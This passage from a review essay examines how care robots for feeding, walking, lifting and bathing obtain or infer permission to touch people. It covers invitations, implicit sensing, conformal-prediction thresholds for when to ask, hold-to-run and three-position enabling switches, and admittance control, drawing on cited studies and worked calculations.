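A robot can also invite contact and let the person make it. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* (Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 robots that combine speech with touch. In one experiment with 50 students, the humanoid robot Pepper held out a hand or opened its arms. The students rarely responded to the gestures alone, but responded much more often when Pepper also said something like "Let me shake your hand". The invitations made no difference to how safe or likeable they found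 the robot.

HuggieBot, a padded robot that hugs people, begins by asking, "Can I have a hug, please?", and the person decides whether to step forward. Across two studies with 48 people, participants disliked having to press a button to start the hug. This suggests that people can dislike how they have to say yes even if they don't mind being asked. The review can't establish what people want from a machine that lifts or washes them, because most of its studies were short laboratory sessions and it leaves out touch that serves only a practical purpose, such as supporting or moving someone.

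Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to care in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*. Twenty-four healthy adults aged 68 to 88 walked beside a wheeled robot. In three of the four conditions, the robot held out an arm, asked the person to take it in a particular way and waited until they did. In the fourth, the person walked without touching the robot.

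On average, participants rated resting a forearm on the robot's arm 8.9 out of 10, walking without contact 8.6, holding the robot's wrist 8.5, and linking arms 7.4. Linking arms kept people closest to the robot and gave them the least room to move, which may be why they liked it less. Skin responses were slightly stronger when people linked arms or rested a forearm than when they walked without contact, so people can rate a touch highly and still be a little more tense.

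Every contact condition began with an invitation, so the experiment can't show how much the invitation contributed. An experimenter also drove the robot from two metres behind, and all the participants could walk without it.

Frailer people may choose differently. Leven and colleagues describe an earlier study by Piezzo and Suzuki in a nursing home, where four residents could walk with Pepper without contact, with a hand on one of its shoulders, or behind it with a hand on each shoulder. Only one chose to touch it. Four people are very few, but a robot that took their arms without asking would have overridden the preference of the other three.

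### What the touch is for and where it lands

The purpose of a touch seems to matter in videos as well as in person. In *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo showed 163 people online videos of a robot taking a patient's temperature or patting his arm to comfort him. Viewers who saw the robot make contact rated the temperature-taking 7.3 out of 9 for appropriateness and the pat 4.5.

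This seems to repeat Chen and colleagues' finding about cleaning and comfort. But the robot explained what it was going to do and asked the patient to hold out his arm before taking his temperature, whereas it patted him without asking. Some of the difference could therefore come from the request.

The part of the body matters too. *PrioriTouch* (2025) describes a survey in which 98 adults, half of them disabled and 42 aged 65 or over, marked on a diagram of 37 body regions where they would be comfortable with a robot touching them. They chose arms and hands most often. For firmer support, they mostly chose the back.

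In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Leven and colleagues, people's contact with the robot was mainly through their arms, which is one of the easiest cases. Someone who doesn't mind an unannounced wipe of the forearm may feel very differently about a robot washing between their legs.

Robotic bathing is hard to test directly, and researchers have mostly asked people to imagine it. In *Showering Barriers and Interaction Preferences of Older Adults with Mobility Disabilities*, Bhowmick, Shahid and colleagues (2026) showed videos of robotic showerheads to six wheelchair or scooter users aged 63 to 77 and six people with caregiving experience. Participants strongly preferred voice control because it takes little physical effort, and many also wanted to be able to move the showerhead by hand. They thought gestures were impractical. In all three modes, the showerhead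 followed the user's commands, so the study doesn't show whether participants would accept one that planned its own path and asked for approval.

### What people choose after days of use

What people say they want after one session may differ from what they would choose after a month. Questions that reassure someone at first could become irritating after dozens of meals, and one participant expected announcements to become annoying. Or people might learn where the robot makes mistakes and want it to ask more often.

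Few studies last long enough to show whether people want to be asked before each movement. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), which itself describes a home trial, notes that researchers have put relatively few robot arms into homes for repeated use. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of robots for household tasks, calls for studies with physically disabled people and studies of how preferences change as people get used to a robot.

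Researchers can record people's choices as well as their opinions. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial to set how much the robot arm helped, and looked at how often they changed it during a task. A similar control for confirmation requests would show which ones people turn off. It would need to stay in people's homes for weeks, because someone may try a setting once in a laboratory out of curiosity.

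*Independence in the Home* (2023) describes a longer trial, in which Henry, a man with quadriplegia, controlled a mobile robot at home for a week. He rated it after each task and at the end of each day, and on the sixth day he chose all the tasks himself. On the fifth day, the researchers compared driving with and without software assistance. This comparison could show whether the assistance helped him that day, but not whether he would still want it after a month.

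Jonathan Ko's five days with the Washington arm provide the closest evidence on this question. He settled on pressing a button himself to bring the fork to his mouth. He may have preferred to confirm each movement, but the software had made mistakes about where his face was, which gave him a reason not to rely on it. If the robot had found his mouth every time, he might have been happy to let it carry on without asking.

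## Can a robot ask less often and leave the person in control?

Answering 90 questions in a meal takes effort and can interrupt conversation. In an emergency, waiting for an answer can also be dangerous.

People may also stop thinking about their answers. The woman who wants 27 of the 30 bites a robot offers her at a meal would be right 90% of the time if she said yes without looking. A better robot makes this habit more tempting. If she wanted 299 of every 300 bites, looking carefully would change her answer about once in ten meals.

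### Do people stop paying attention?

People who receive too many alerts begin to ignore them, a related problem that researchers call alert fatigue. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to send fewer alerts. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site while they checked pictures of objects it had found. In one ten-minute session, the robot raised an alert whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In another, software trained on earlier missions determined when the robot asked for help.

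The fixed rules produced an average of 17.0 alerts per session, and 47% of them led to a useful intervention. The trained software produced 10.7, and 63% led to one. People may have taken the rarer alerts more seriously. But the software also timed its alerts for moments when help was more likely to work, so the experiment can't show how much of the higher rate came from people paying more attention.

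The workload scores suggest that robots should not stop asking questions altogether. They averaged 44 with the fixed rules and 39 with the trained software, but 52 in a session with no alerts, when participants had to spot every problem themselves. A few well-timed questions can be less tiring than having to watch a robot constantly, which was Jonathan Ko's main complaint about his feeding arm.

This is only indirect evidence about care robots, because Jiang and colleagues' participants were giving a robot advice, not permission to touch them, and had only ten minutes to form a habit. People might stay attentive for longer with a feeding robot, since a fork near the face is harder to ignore than an alert on a screen and a careless yes has an immediate result. But someone who eats with a robot three times a day also says yes far more often, which could make the answer habitual.

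Two diners approved an empty fork from the Washington arm, and a longer trial could use such mistakes to measure attention. The robot will sometimes fail to pick up food anyway, so researchers could compare how often a diner approves an empty fork in the first week and in the fourth. If the rate rises, the confirmation step is protecting the diner less than it appears to.

### Timing a bite from chewing

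A robot can ask less often by using implicit control, in which it acts by itself but adjusts to signals that the person gives naturally. The wearable system in *WAFFLE* uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses to detect head movements and chewing, and a microphone against the throat to detect the vibrations of swallowing and speech.

Twice a second, the software uses the latest second of data to estimate the time until the next bite. The robot moves the food towards the mouth if the estimate is at or below a threshold, and stops where it is if the estimate is above it. The user sets the threshold on a scale from 1 (cautious) to 5 (assertive), and the middle setting corresponds to six seconds. At that setting, if a woman finishes chewing and the estimate falls to five seconds, the robot starts moving the spoon towards her mouth. If she then turns to answer a friend and the estimate rises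 to eight, the robot stops the spoon in mid-air.

The team trained the software on meals eaten by 14 people without impairments. Six controlled the spoon's approach with a hold-to-run button. The other eight believed the robot was autonomous, but a researcher was working the button.

The system's predictions alone aren't impressive. Its estimates were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average wait. At the middle setting, its decisions to move or stop matched those of the six people with buttons about 67% of the time, while a robot that never moved would have matched them about 60% of the time. The six were also an imperfect standard, because they weren't consistent about whether to advance the spoon during chewing.

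The diners were much happier than one would expect from these numbers. In the main trial, 15 people without impairments, aged 19 to 28, sat in a wheelchair with straps restricting their movement. An Obi fed them and timed their bites using the wearable sensors, an open-mouth signal they had to give to a camera, or a fixed 45-second interval.

| Number of participants, out of 15 | Wearable sensors | Open mouth | Every 45 seconds |
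|---|---|---|---|
| Found the timing appropriate when eating alone | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Found the timing appropriate in conversation | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Said bites came at the right time when eating alone | 13 | 9 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 15 ranked the sensors first overall. They rated their feeling of control similarly for the sensors and the open-mouth signal, but the sensors took less physical effort. Poor predictions could produce good meals partly because the system makes a new decision every half second, so a mistaken pause may be too short to bother anyone.

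The design of the comparison favoured the sensors in two ways. First, the 45-second interval was long, and nobody who ate alone found it right. Second, once the camera detected an open mouth, the robot completed its whole approach, whereas the sensors could stop it at any point. One participant liked the sensors because the robot waited if the participant began to chew or talk during its approach. Some of the preference for implicit control may therefore have been a preference for a robot that can be interrupted. A fairer comparison would have included an open-mouth signal with a working pause during the approach.

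The team then tried the sensors at home with two people who have motor impairments, using the *FEAST* robot. A man with a spinal cord injury chose the most cautious setting, and a woman with multiple sclerosis chose the most assertive. Each ate six bites alone and six in conversation, and both said the timing was appropriate. Both gave the highest possible rating for feeling in control when they ate alone. The robot paused when the woman sneezed, and she thought it did "way better" than her caregivers, who sometimes offered food while she was still chewing.

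The results from these 24 bites are encouraging. The two people had used *FEAST* with deliberate signals before, but they didn't compare the methods directly in this trial.

The home version also changed how the robot approaches the mouth. In the earlier trial, people opened their mouths as the spoon arrived, and the software wrongly treated this as a reason to stop. The team therefore made the robot finish its approach once it was within five centimetres of the mouth. This prevents those false stops, but turning away or starting to speak no longer stops the robot through the sensors over that distance. *FEAST* has other safety features, but anyone using implicit control needs a separate stop that works over the last five centimetres.

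### Adjusting to a face

CRAFTT, a system from Imperial College London, uses a camera to look for discomfort in facial expressions, head movements and gaze. It first records what is normal for each person. When the person departs from that baseline, the software changes how fast the feeding arm approaches and how far from the mouth it stops, balancing comfort against speed and the effort of reaching for the food. Twenty-six people without motor impairments tried both CRAFTT and a version that didn't adapt, without being told which was which.

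*Control Without Control* analyses what people said about both systems. All 11 comments about workload (seven on the wearable sensors, four on CRAFTT) described less effort. Of the comments about control, 11 of 15 on the sensors and 13 of 15 on CRAFTT described a robot that seemed to respond to the person. These figures count comments, not participants. One person classified the comments for each system, and some of the paper's authors had helped build the systems, so the themes are more useful than the proportions.

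The comments show that people can feel in control without giving commands, and that they can overestimate how much control they have. One CRAFTT participant said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions", but the paper describes adjustments only to speed and distance. If this participant had needed to stop the arm, an alarmed expression might only have slowed it down.

One CRAFTT user praised the adaptive robot for being faster and another for being slower, and one liked it to come closer while another wanted it further away. All nine comments about this kind of adjustment were positive. Answering a series of questions to set these preferences would be tedious, and some people might not know what they prefer until the arm is moving. Facial signals therefore seem better suited to adjusting speed and distance than to deciding whether the robot should approach at all.

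Implicit control gave people extra work when the software misread them. One person who wore the sensors said the system sometimes missed that they were still chewing, so they had to monitor it. Some felt they had to sit unnaturally still to get their food. A few preferred opening their mouths because it was a definite signal, and one of them complained of having to think of something to do when they wanted the robot to wait.

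Facial expressions may be harder to read in the people who most need help. Parkinson's disease can make a face less expressive, and a stroke can weaken one side of it. Comparing each person's expression with their own normal one should help, but a camera can detect little if someone's expression hardly changes when they are uncomfortable. A trial with 26 people without motor impairments can't show how often that would happen.

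### Asking only when unsure

Another way to reduce the number of questions is for the robot to ask only when its software can't settle on one action. Having the robot act when the software is at least 90% confident, for example, and ask otherwise can be unreliable, because language models and other learned systems often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Actions rated at 90% confidence might be right only 60% of the time.

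Conformal prediction is a statistical method that instead sets the threshold from the software's past performance. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Suppose a feeding robot can bring the next bite, wait or offer a drink, and its designer wants the right action to pass the threshold 90% of the time.

First, the designer collects examples. At 19 moments during meals, the software gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the diner says which action was right. The designer keeps only the score that the software gave to the right action, and sorts the 19 scores from highest to lowest. With N examples and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the score in position:

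⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18

The brackets mean rounding up. Position 18 of 19 is the second-lowest score. Say that it is 0.25.

At each moment, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.25. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person.

| Action | Score while she looks at her plate | Score while she looks at a friend |
|---|---|---|
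| Bring the next bite | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Wait | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Offer a drink | 0.03 | 0.08 |

When the person eating looks at her plate, bringing a bite is the only option that passes the robot's test, so the robot brings one. When she looks at her friend, bringing a bite and waiting both pass, so the robot asks which she wants.

If all 20 moments come from the same kind of meal, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The right action falls below the threshold only if its score is one of the two lowest, which has at most a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening. This limit holds even if the software scores actions poorly.

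A stricter target makes the robot ask more often. At 95%, the formula gives position 19, the lowest score. If that score is 0.05, waiting also passes in the first case, and the robot asks about a bite it would otherwise have brought.

Stricter targets also require more examples. The formula requires at least 99 examples for a 1% error rate and 999 for 0.1%. At one answer per bite and 30 bites per meal, collecting 999 would take about 33 meals. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took between an hour and a half and four hours to label. So the diner may have to answer many questions at the start to answer fewer later.

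### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all moments, including those when the robot asks. It doesn't mean that the robot is right in 90% of the cases where it acts without asking. Suppose that it asks at 60% of moments and that the right action is always among the options it offers. All the errors then fall in the other 40%, where the error rate could be as high as:

0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 25%

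A person who usually hears sensible questions from the robot might not suspect that up to a quarter of the movements it makes without asking are mistakes. Designers of robots that touch people should measure this error rate directly.

The guarantee from conformal prediction also gives every mistake the same weight. Offering a drink too early counts as much as bringing a fork towards someone who is coughing. A designer could set a stricter target for movements near the face, or require confirmation for those movements and use conformal prediction only for choices such as which food comes next.

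The guarantee can fail if new situations differ from the examples. A diner who catches a cold may cough and pause more than she did when she labelled her meals. The steps of a task also affect one another. For example, a badly placed bowl changes the later steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the assumption of interchangeable examples is less plausible for such sequences. Ren and colleagues deal with this by treating a whole task as one example and scoring it by its weakest step. This restores the guarantee for the whole task if new tasks resemble the old ones.

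Finally, the guarantee assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly. Someone who says yes out of habit breaks this assumption, and the mathematics includes no way to detect it.

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the robots still asked for help often. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but its language model had been told only some of them. With a target of completing 75% of tasks, it completed 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, which kept adding options until their combined confidence passed a set level, it asked at 72% of steps. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot in a familiar home might ask less.

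In a second experiment, in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, above the target of 85%. It completed the task in only 76% because it sometimes dropped objects or failed to grasp them, and the guarantee didn't cover those failures.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) present software that predicts the results of several possible movements, describes each result in words, and adds the option "none of the above". If only one movement passes the threshold, the robot makes it. If several options pass, the robot asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks someone to correct the movement by hand.

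Their work also explains why overconfident software makes a robot ask too much. If the software sometimes gives the right action a score of only 0.02 because it scores a wrong one too high, the threshold has to drop to about 0.02 to include the right action, and nearly every other action passes too. Yuan and colleagues reduced the problem by having a language model first list what the person might have meant. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the model has to list the possibility that the speaker is left-handed before it scores any movement.

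In a task with a cup and two bins, a person had to step in or answer a question for 6% of the robot's steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched and intervened as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its software disagreed. In a harder task with a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order. Neither task involved a person's body, and counting a question as a single step makes answering look easy, which it may not be for someone who has to swallow before speaking.

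*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a feeding robot that estimates how much work a question would cause the user and asks for help with unfamiliar food only when the answer seems worth that work. In simulation and in a study of 19 people, one of whom had severe mobility limitations, this method balanced success and workload better than always asking or never asking. It also accounted for the higher workload that questions cause people with limited mobility.

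Asking less often when a person finds it hard to answer is considerate if the question is how to spear a piece of melon. It would be a bad rule for permission, because the people who find it hardest to answer would get the fewest chances to refuse. Jiang and colleagues' software raises a similar concern because it learned to ask more often when it predicted that the person's help would lead to progress, and refusing a bite doesn't help the robot make progress.

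### Does being ready count as saying yes?

All these methods estimate what a person wants, which is not the same as getting their permission. When a man stops chewing, the sensors can detect that his mouth is free, but he may be full or about to speak, and he hasn't agreed to another bite.

The objection is stronger for the wearable sensors because they let the robot continue when the person sits still and stop it when she chews, talks or makes large head movements. Someone who is still because the fork frightens her may produce much the same readings as someone who is waiting for it. This is close to a veto window in which the person objects by moving, so it is least suitable for people who can barely move.

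The usual reply is that the person can agree beforehand to be asked less often. A diner who turns on the sensors, chooses how assertive the robot should be and can turn the sensors off again has decided how she wants to be fed, so she doesn't have to decide again at every bite. She might similarly tell a caregiver to keep going until she shakes her head. Two people each used *FEAST* at home for three meals and managed to adapt it to their needs, and Nanavati and colleagues let users make each of the Washington arm's three waits automatic.

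A privacy study suggests that asking can still increase trust after a person has given general permission. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed 200 people videos of a robot helping a human coach. Although the viewers knew that the client had already given the robot access to activity tracker data, they rated the robot as more trustworthy, and its handling of private information as more appropriate, when it asked the client before sharing what it had learned. Telling the client more about what it had inferred made no significant difference.

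The robot asked once before the session rather than before each disclosure, and the client could approve everything, nothing, or particular items. A feeding robot could likewise ask at the start of a meal whether to time the bites itself, which foods to offer and how close to come. But the study was about data, and people may want to be asked more often about touch. A disclosure about someone's private life is also hard to take back, whereas a diner can refuse the next bite.

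Prior agreement seems enough when the robot's spoon moves slowly and stops easily, and the person being fed chose the setting herself. It is less convincing when the robot starts a different kind of contact, such as wiping her face after feeding her, because she may not have had that in mind when she agreed. She also needs to be able to withdraw her agreement during the meal, using a control that works when her mouth is full.

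The reply is weakest for people with cognitive disabilities. They could benefit most from a robot that infers when they are ready, but they may struggle to understand the setting, remember that it is on, or work out how to turn it off.

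## Can physical contact serve as the permission to move?

A hold-to-run control might work better for someone who has trouble remembering that a robot's automatic setting is on, or how to turn it off. It needs no setting, and the user withdraws permission to move by letting go.

Physical contact works well as permission when the person is alert and can grip and release freely. Many people who need care robots can't, so their touch may not mean yes.

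### Letting go and clenching

The idea is older than robots. Electric trams in the early 20th century had dead man's switches, which were handles or pedals that the driver had to keep pressed to stop the brakes from coming on. Most motorised lawnmowers now have a similar switch.

A dead man's switch detects only that something is pressing it. In 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, died of a heart attack at the controls, and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Many modern trains therefore also sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake if the driver doesn't respond. On a care robot, the same check would require the user to confirm every minute or so that the robot may keep moving.

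Factory technicians who work close to a robot arm often hold a three-position enabling switch, described in IDEC's manufacturer's guide *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* In position 1, the hand is relaxed and the robot can't move. A light press puts the switch in position 2, which allows movement. A hard squeeze pushes it into position 3, which stops the robot again. The technician then has to let go completely and press again before the robot can move, so relaxing a clenched hand doesn't restart it.

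Position 3 exists because a startled person may either let go or grip harder, and nobody can predict which. *Operation of enabling switches*, another technical guide, quotes an American robot standard's note that tests have found both reactions. With a two-position switch, a technician who clenched in fright would keep the robot moving.

The *Safety manual for robot* from ABB, an industrial robot maker, instructs workers to take the switch with them whenever they enter the robot's work area, so that there is a single point of control. By the same reasoning, a man whose arm is in a robot's grip should hold the switch himself rather than leave it with a carer across the room. But he might have to keep it pressed for several minutes, and the American standard warns designers to consider the strain of doing so.

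### Leading a robot by the hand

A person can also use touch to direct a robot. Before Tiffany Chen led the experiment in which Cody wiped students' forearms, she and Charles Kemp developed a way to lead the robot by its arms. In *Lead me by the hand*, Chen and Kemp (2010) call this a direct physical interface, meaning that a person influences the robot's behaviour by touching its body. They had patient lifting in mind, where a nurse would need to bring the robot to the bed and position its arms.

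According to Hizook, a robotics website, the software uses the forces on the ends of the robot's arms, together with their positions, to set how fast the wheeled base drives forwards or backwards and how fast it turns. The same inputs control a vertical actuator. When the nurse pushes the arms towards the robot's body or pulls them away, the angles of its shoulders change, which moves the base sideways. The nurse can control all four movements at once.

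Eighteen nurses from the Atlanta area tried this interface and a comparable gamepad in a laboratory for *A Direct Physical Interface for Navigation and Positioning* (Chen and Kemp, 2011). Touch significantly outperformed the gamepad on several objective and subjective measures. The nurses tended to push harder and command higher speeds when driving the robot somewhere than when positioning it. They seem to have adjusted to the task much as they would when guiding a colleague.

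That is good evidence that nurses can steer a robot by touch, but it doesn't cover patients, who would have been in the robot's arms while someone else led it.

### Force in, velocity out

Engineers often use admittance control to turn a push into movement. *Design and Development of a Locomotion Interface for Virtual Reality* (2025) gives a standard definition of an admittance controller, which "measures force and displays motion". An impedance controller instead measures motion and produces a force.

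Callon, Nadeau and Girard (2022), in *Controller design and experimental evaluation of a motorised assistance*, applied admittance control to a floor lift, a wheeled frame that carries a patient in a sling while a caregiver pushes. They added a motorised wheel and a force sensor in the handle. The software calculates the speed of the wheel from this equation:

F = M × dv/dt + b × v

F is the caregiver's push, v is the speed the motor should produce, and dv/dt is how quickly that speed changes. The designer chooses M, a virtual mass, and b, a virtual resistance. The lift then handles much the same with a light patient on concrete as with a heavy one on carpet.

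At a steady speed, dv/dt is zero, so v = F ÷ b. If b is 37.5 newton-seconds per metre, a push of 30 newtons gives:

30 ÷ 37.5 = 0.8 metres per second

The lift's top speed is a slow walk. With a higher resistance, reaching that speed took a push of 70 newtons, and people had no difficulty driving the lift at either setting.

When the caregiver lets go, withdrawing permission to move, F drops to zero immediately, but the lift slows gradually. If M is 37.5 kilograms, a value chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, a lift moving at 0.8 metres per second would still be moving at about 0.3 metres per second one second later, and would coast 0.8 metres in total.

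A smaller virtual mass would stop the lift sooner, but it would also make starts and stops more abrupt for the frail person in the sling. Callon and colleagues chose the fastest response that kept acceleration within a recommended limit for comfort. They also built a version that increases resistance when the caregiver pushes against the direction of travel, so the lift slows sooner. In tests with seven participants, this version took 66% less effort to push than an unassisted lift and was 28% easier to manoeuvre, with similar comfort for the passenger.

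The patient's touch has no such effect, because the only force sensor is in the caregiver's handle. If the patient grabbed a door frame, the software would treat the pull as extra resistance, and the motor would apply more force to maintain its speed.

### Walkers that check for a hand

With a walking robot, the person who needs help can hold the handle themselves. *CARE* (Ravankar, Tafrishi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Japanese project in which several robots work together in a mock care home. In one demonstration, a person in bed asks for help getting to the living room. A motorised walker drives to the bed and locks its brakes. It releases them only after force plates by the bed detect that the person has stood up and sensors on the handrail help confirm that they are in the correct position.

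From there, the person shares the steering with the software. The walker's velocity is a weighted average of the commands from the person, a route planner and an assistive controller. The weights change with nearby obstacles and with how safely the person seems to be moving. If the weights were 0.5 for the person, 1 for the planner and 0.5 for the controller, the person's share would be:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 25%

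So holding the handrail lets the walker move, but it doesn't guarantee that the person chooses the direction.

When the person lets go, the system treats this as the end of use and sends the walker back to its base. That makes sense if they have just sat down, but someone might let go to open a door or adjust their clothes and still need the walker beside them. It would be safer for the walker to brake when the person lets go, and to leave only after another sensor detects, or the person confirms, that they are seated.

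For a German project, Schneider, Brünett and colleagues (2024), in *HoLLiECares*, analysed videos of nurses accompanying patients and saw that nurse and patient agreed on a route partly through the forces between them. The team wanted its robot, HoLLiE, to do the same when accompanying patients to an examination room, instead of setting the path and pace itself.

The patient rests a forearm on the robot's arm, and sensors at the robot's shoulder joints measure the forces. The software uses these measurements to continuously estimate how fast the patient wants to walk and turn. It then seeks a compromise with the robot's own plan using a tit-for-tat strategy, in which each side's concessions depend on the other's. A patient who wanted to take a corner more widely could lean outwards, and the robot could give way.

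This negotiation worked in simulation, but hardware and integration problems kept it from working in the two hospitals, where patients tried the forearm rest while someone drove the robot by remote control. The arms also weren't designed to support an adult. The team set a limit of 20 kg for the tests, about a quarter of a typical patient's weight, so the robot could help someone keep their balance but couldn't hold them if they collapsed.

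### Command, presence and consent

A hand on a robot can tell it where to go, show that someone is in position and hasn't let go, or express consent to what the robot is doing. Sensors can measure a command fairly well and detect presence less reliably, but they can't detect consent, so a designer has to infer it from the circumstances.

The nurse who leads Cody by the arm is giving it a command. If Cody is carrying a patient, the nurse's touch doesn't show whether the patient agrees to move. The Japanese walker uses the grip first as proof that the user is present and then, together with other inputs, as a command.

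A patient could agree to every step of the walk with HoLLiE without agreeing to the examination at the end. Schneider and colleagues note that a patient might change their mind halfway. A nurse could talk through the patient's worries, but HoLLiE's force sensors would detect only that the patient had slowed down or pulled away.

Touch is also weak evidence of consent if the person can't safely break contact. A nurse can let go of Cody's arm and step back. A man with weak legs may hold on to a walker that is going too fast because he would fall if he let go. A woman in the arms of a lifting robot touches it throughout the lift, whether or not she wants to be there.

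So a designer should treat contact as permission only if the person can let go without being hurt and knows that letting go stops the robot. Even then, contact, like an agreement given in advance, covers only movements that the person can reasonably expect.

### When a hand gives the wrong signal

Some people can't press a handle in the way the software requires. A stroke often weakens one side of the body, and a walker that compares the forces from two hands will misread a push from only one. *Vision-Based Fuzzy Control System for Smart Walkers* (Chalaki, Zakerimanesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that pushing straight ahead with one hand also twists the handlebar, so the walker turns. To go straight, the person has to twist their wrist the other way.

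The proposed alternative uses a camera to measure the angle between the upper arm and the body. The software combines this angle with the twist on the handle to work out whether the person wants to turn, while the force of the push still sets the forward speed. Compared with the ordinary controller, this reduced the twisting effort at the right wrist by about 80% when walking straight and 81% when turning right, but only 13% when turning left. The five participants were healthy people aged 23 to 35 who used one hand, so the study shows that the method can work mechanically, but not how well it would work with the posture and fatigue of someone who has had a stroke.

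Tremor causes a different problem. Suppose that a woman's hand slips out of the middle position of an enabling switch once every 20 seconds on average, at random, and that a robot needs 60 seconds to pull a sleeve up her arm. She can expect three unwanted stops, and her chance of getting through the movement without any is:

e⁻³ ≈ 5%

A designer could make the robot ignore any break in contact shorter than 0.3 seconds. That would remove many of the false stops, but the robot would keep moving for 0.3 seconds after a real release. At 10 centimetres a second, it would travel another 3 centimetres, which might matter if the sleeve had caught on her thumb.

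If a spasm clenches the hand, a two-position control keeps the robot moving. A three-position switch stops it if the clench is hard enough, which is usually the safer error unless the robot is bearing the person's weight. Some people with brain damage or advanced dementia also have a grasp reflex, in which the hand closes around anything that touches the palm and may not release when they want it to. A light grip could hold the switch in position 2, and the software would register continuous permission. For these people, a grip can't safely count as consent, even when the switch works properly.

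Falling can turn the person's own weight into a command. Imagine a walker with the same virtual resistance as Callon's lift. A push of 15 newtons moves it at 0.4 metres per second. If the person stumbles and falls against the handles with a forward force of 60 newtons, the formula gives:

60 ÷ 37.5 = 1.6 metres per second

The walker would accelerate away from the person just when they need something steady to hold. A speed limit would help, but the software also needs to detect that the push is no longer a command.

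*A Reactive Robotized Interface for Lower Limb Rehabilitation* (2015) describes a standing aid whose handles normally follow a planned path, which the user can alter by pushing or pulling. If the software detects that the user is unstable, it switches to a stabilising mode that amplifies the handles' movement in one direction and prevents it in another, so the same push has a different effect. This could prevent a fall, but if the software mistakes a deliberate movement for a stumble, the user loses some control while still holding the handles.

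Continuous commands can also be a poor fit for people with Parkinson's disease, because some of them have feet that suddenly stop moving as they walk. *A Study on Simultaneous Use of a Robotic Walker* (2021) describes a walker that lets the user set the speed and distance in advance, then start it with a push. The motors bring it up to the chosen speed. The walker is meant to reduce freezing and encourage a steady gait, which might be difficult if it slowed down whenever the user hesitated. Because the user agrees to the whole walk at the start, they need another way to stop the walker if their feet freeze while it is moving.

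### Tasks where the robot touches first

A robot that washes someone has to reach them before they can touch it, and whether people accept this kind of touch depends on its purpose and the part of the body touched. Cody could also give bed baths. According to Georgia Tech's *Robot Cody, Provides a Bed Bath* (2010), a human operator directed it to an area of skin, which it then cleaned by itself. Its target pressing force was 3 newtons, and it stopped if the total force at its wrist exceeded 30 newtons, according to the news site AZoRobotics.

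The force limit was a protective stop that limited how hard Cody could press, but any touch below 30 newtons could continue whether or not the person wanted it. The first person Cody washed was the lead researcher, who said he felt tense at first but never scared. He knew what the robot was going to do, which many patients would not.

A person who can use one hand could hold a separate enabling switch during a bath like this. The robot would start reaching only when they pressed the switch, and would stop if they released or clenched it. This keeps the main advantage of hold-to-run control, but the person no longer feels the robot's movement through their hand. They have to watch the arm instead, which they may not be able to do when it washes their back.

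### Permission without a grip

People with paralysis may still be able to produce a continuous signal by blowing gently into a straw, pressing their head against a pad or tensing a muscle. A breath control could copy the three-position switch. Steady, gentle pressure would let the robot move, and no pressure or a sudden hard puff would stop it, so a gasp or cough would stop it as well. But the person couldn't use it while eating, because they would have to keep their mouth on the straw, and blowing steadily for a minute is tiring or impossible for many people. A head pad has similar limits if the robot is washing or shaving the person's face.

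Henry Evans, who has severe paralysis after a brainstem stroke, uses separate commands instead of physical contact. Kemp explains in *Haptic Sensing for Assistive Robots* that Evans moves a mouse pointer with his head and clicks with his fingers. He has used a robot to shave, wipe his face and pull up a blanket. He can move the robot's arms and head directly or tell it to carry out an action by itself, according to Georgia Tech. Carnegie Mellon University researchers later tested a robot interface in his home, and the university quotes him as saying he takes part because he wants to "manipulate my environment again according to my will".

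Clicking gives him far more choice than a single grip switch would, but permission no longer ends automatically. Once he has started an autonomous action, it continues unless he clicks again to stop it. His head also moves the pointer, so a flinch while the robot is shaving him may move the pointer off the stop button.

A touch-sensitive robot arm can make that less dangerous. Kemp's group fitted an arm with a fabric sleeve containing 41 pressure sensors, and added software designed to keep contact forces low. Evans said the arm "hardly presses against me even when I tell it to", which he considered a good safety feature. But the software was also limiting his commands, so he lost some control over how hard the robot pressed in return for protection from mistakes he might not be able to stop in time. Gentle contact can still be unwanted, so the user still needs a way to refuse it.

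Speech requires no grip and little equipment. Jim Wang led the study of the robot that paused whenever people spoke to it, and Lindahl (2026) quotes him as saying that the team wanted an interface people could use without training. But a spoken yes still counts as permission after the person stops talking. If they faint or can't get the words out, the robot gets no signal to stop, whereas letting go of a handle would have stopped it.

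A carer can also hold the switch and watch the person's face. This may be the only option for someone who can't give any reliable signal, and an attentive carer can recognise distress that sensors would miss. But the carer has to stay for the whole task, which removes much of the independence the robot was supposed to provide. The carer's grip also becomes the permission to move, so the person's objection stops the robot only if the carer notices it and lets go.

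## What should the robot do when there is no time to ask?

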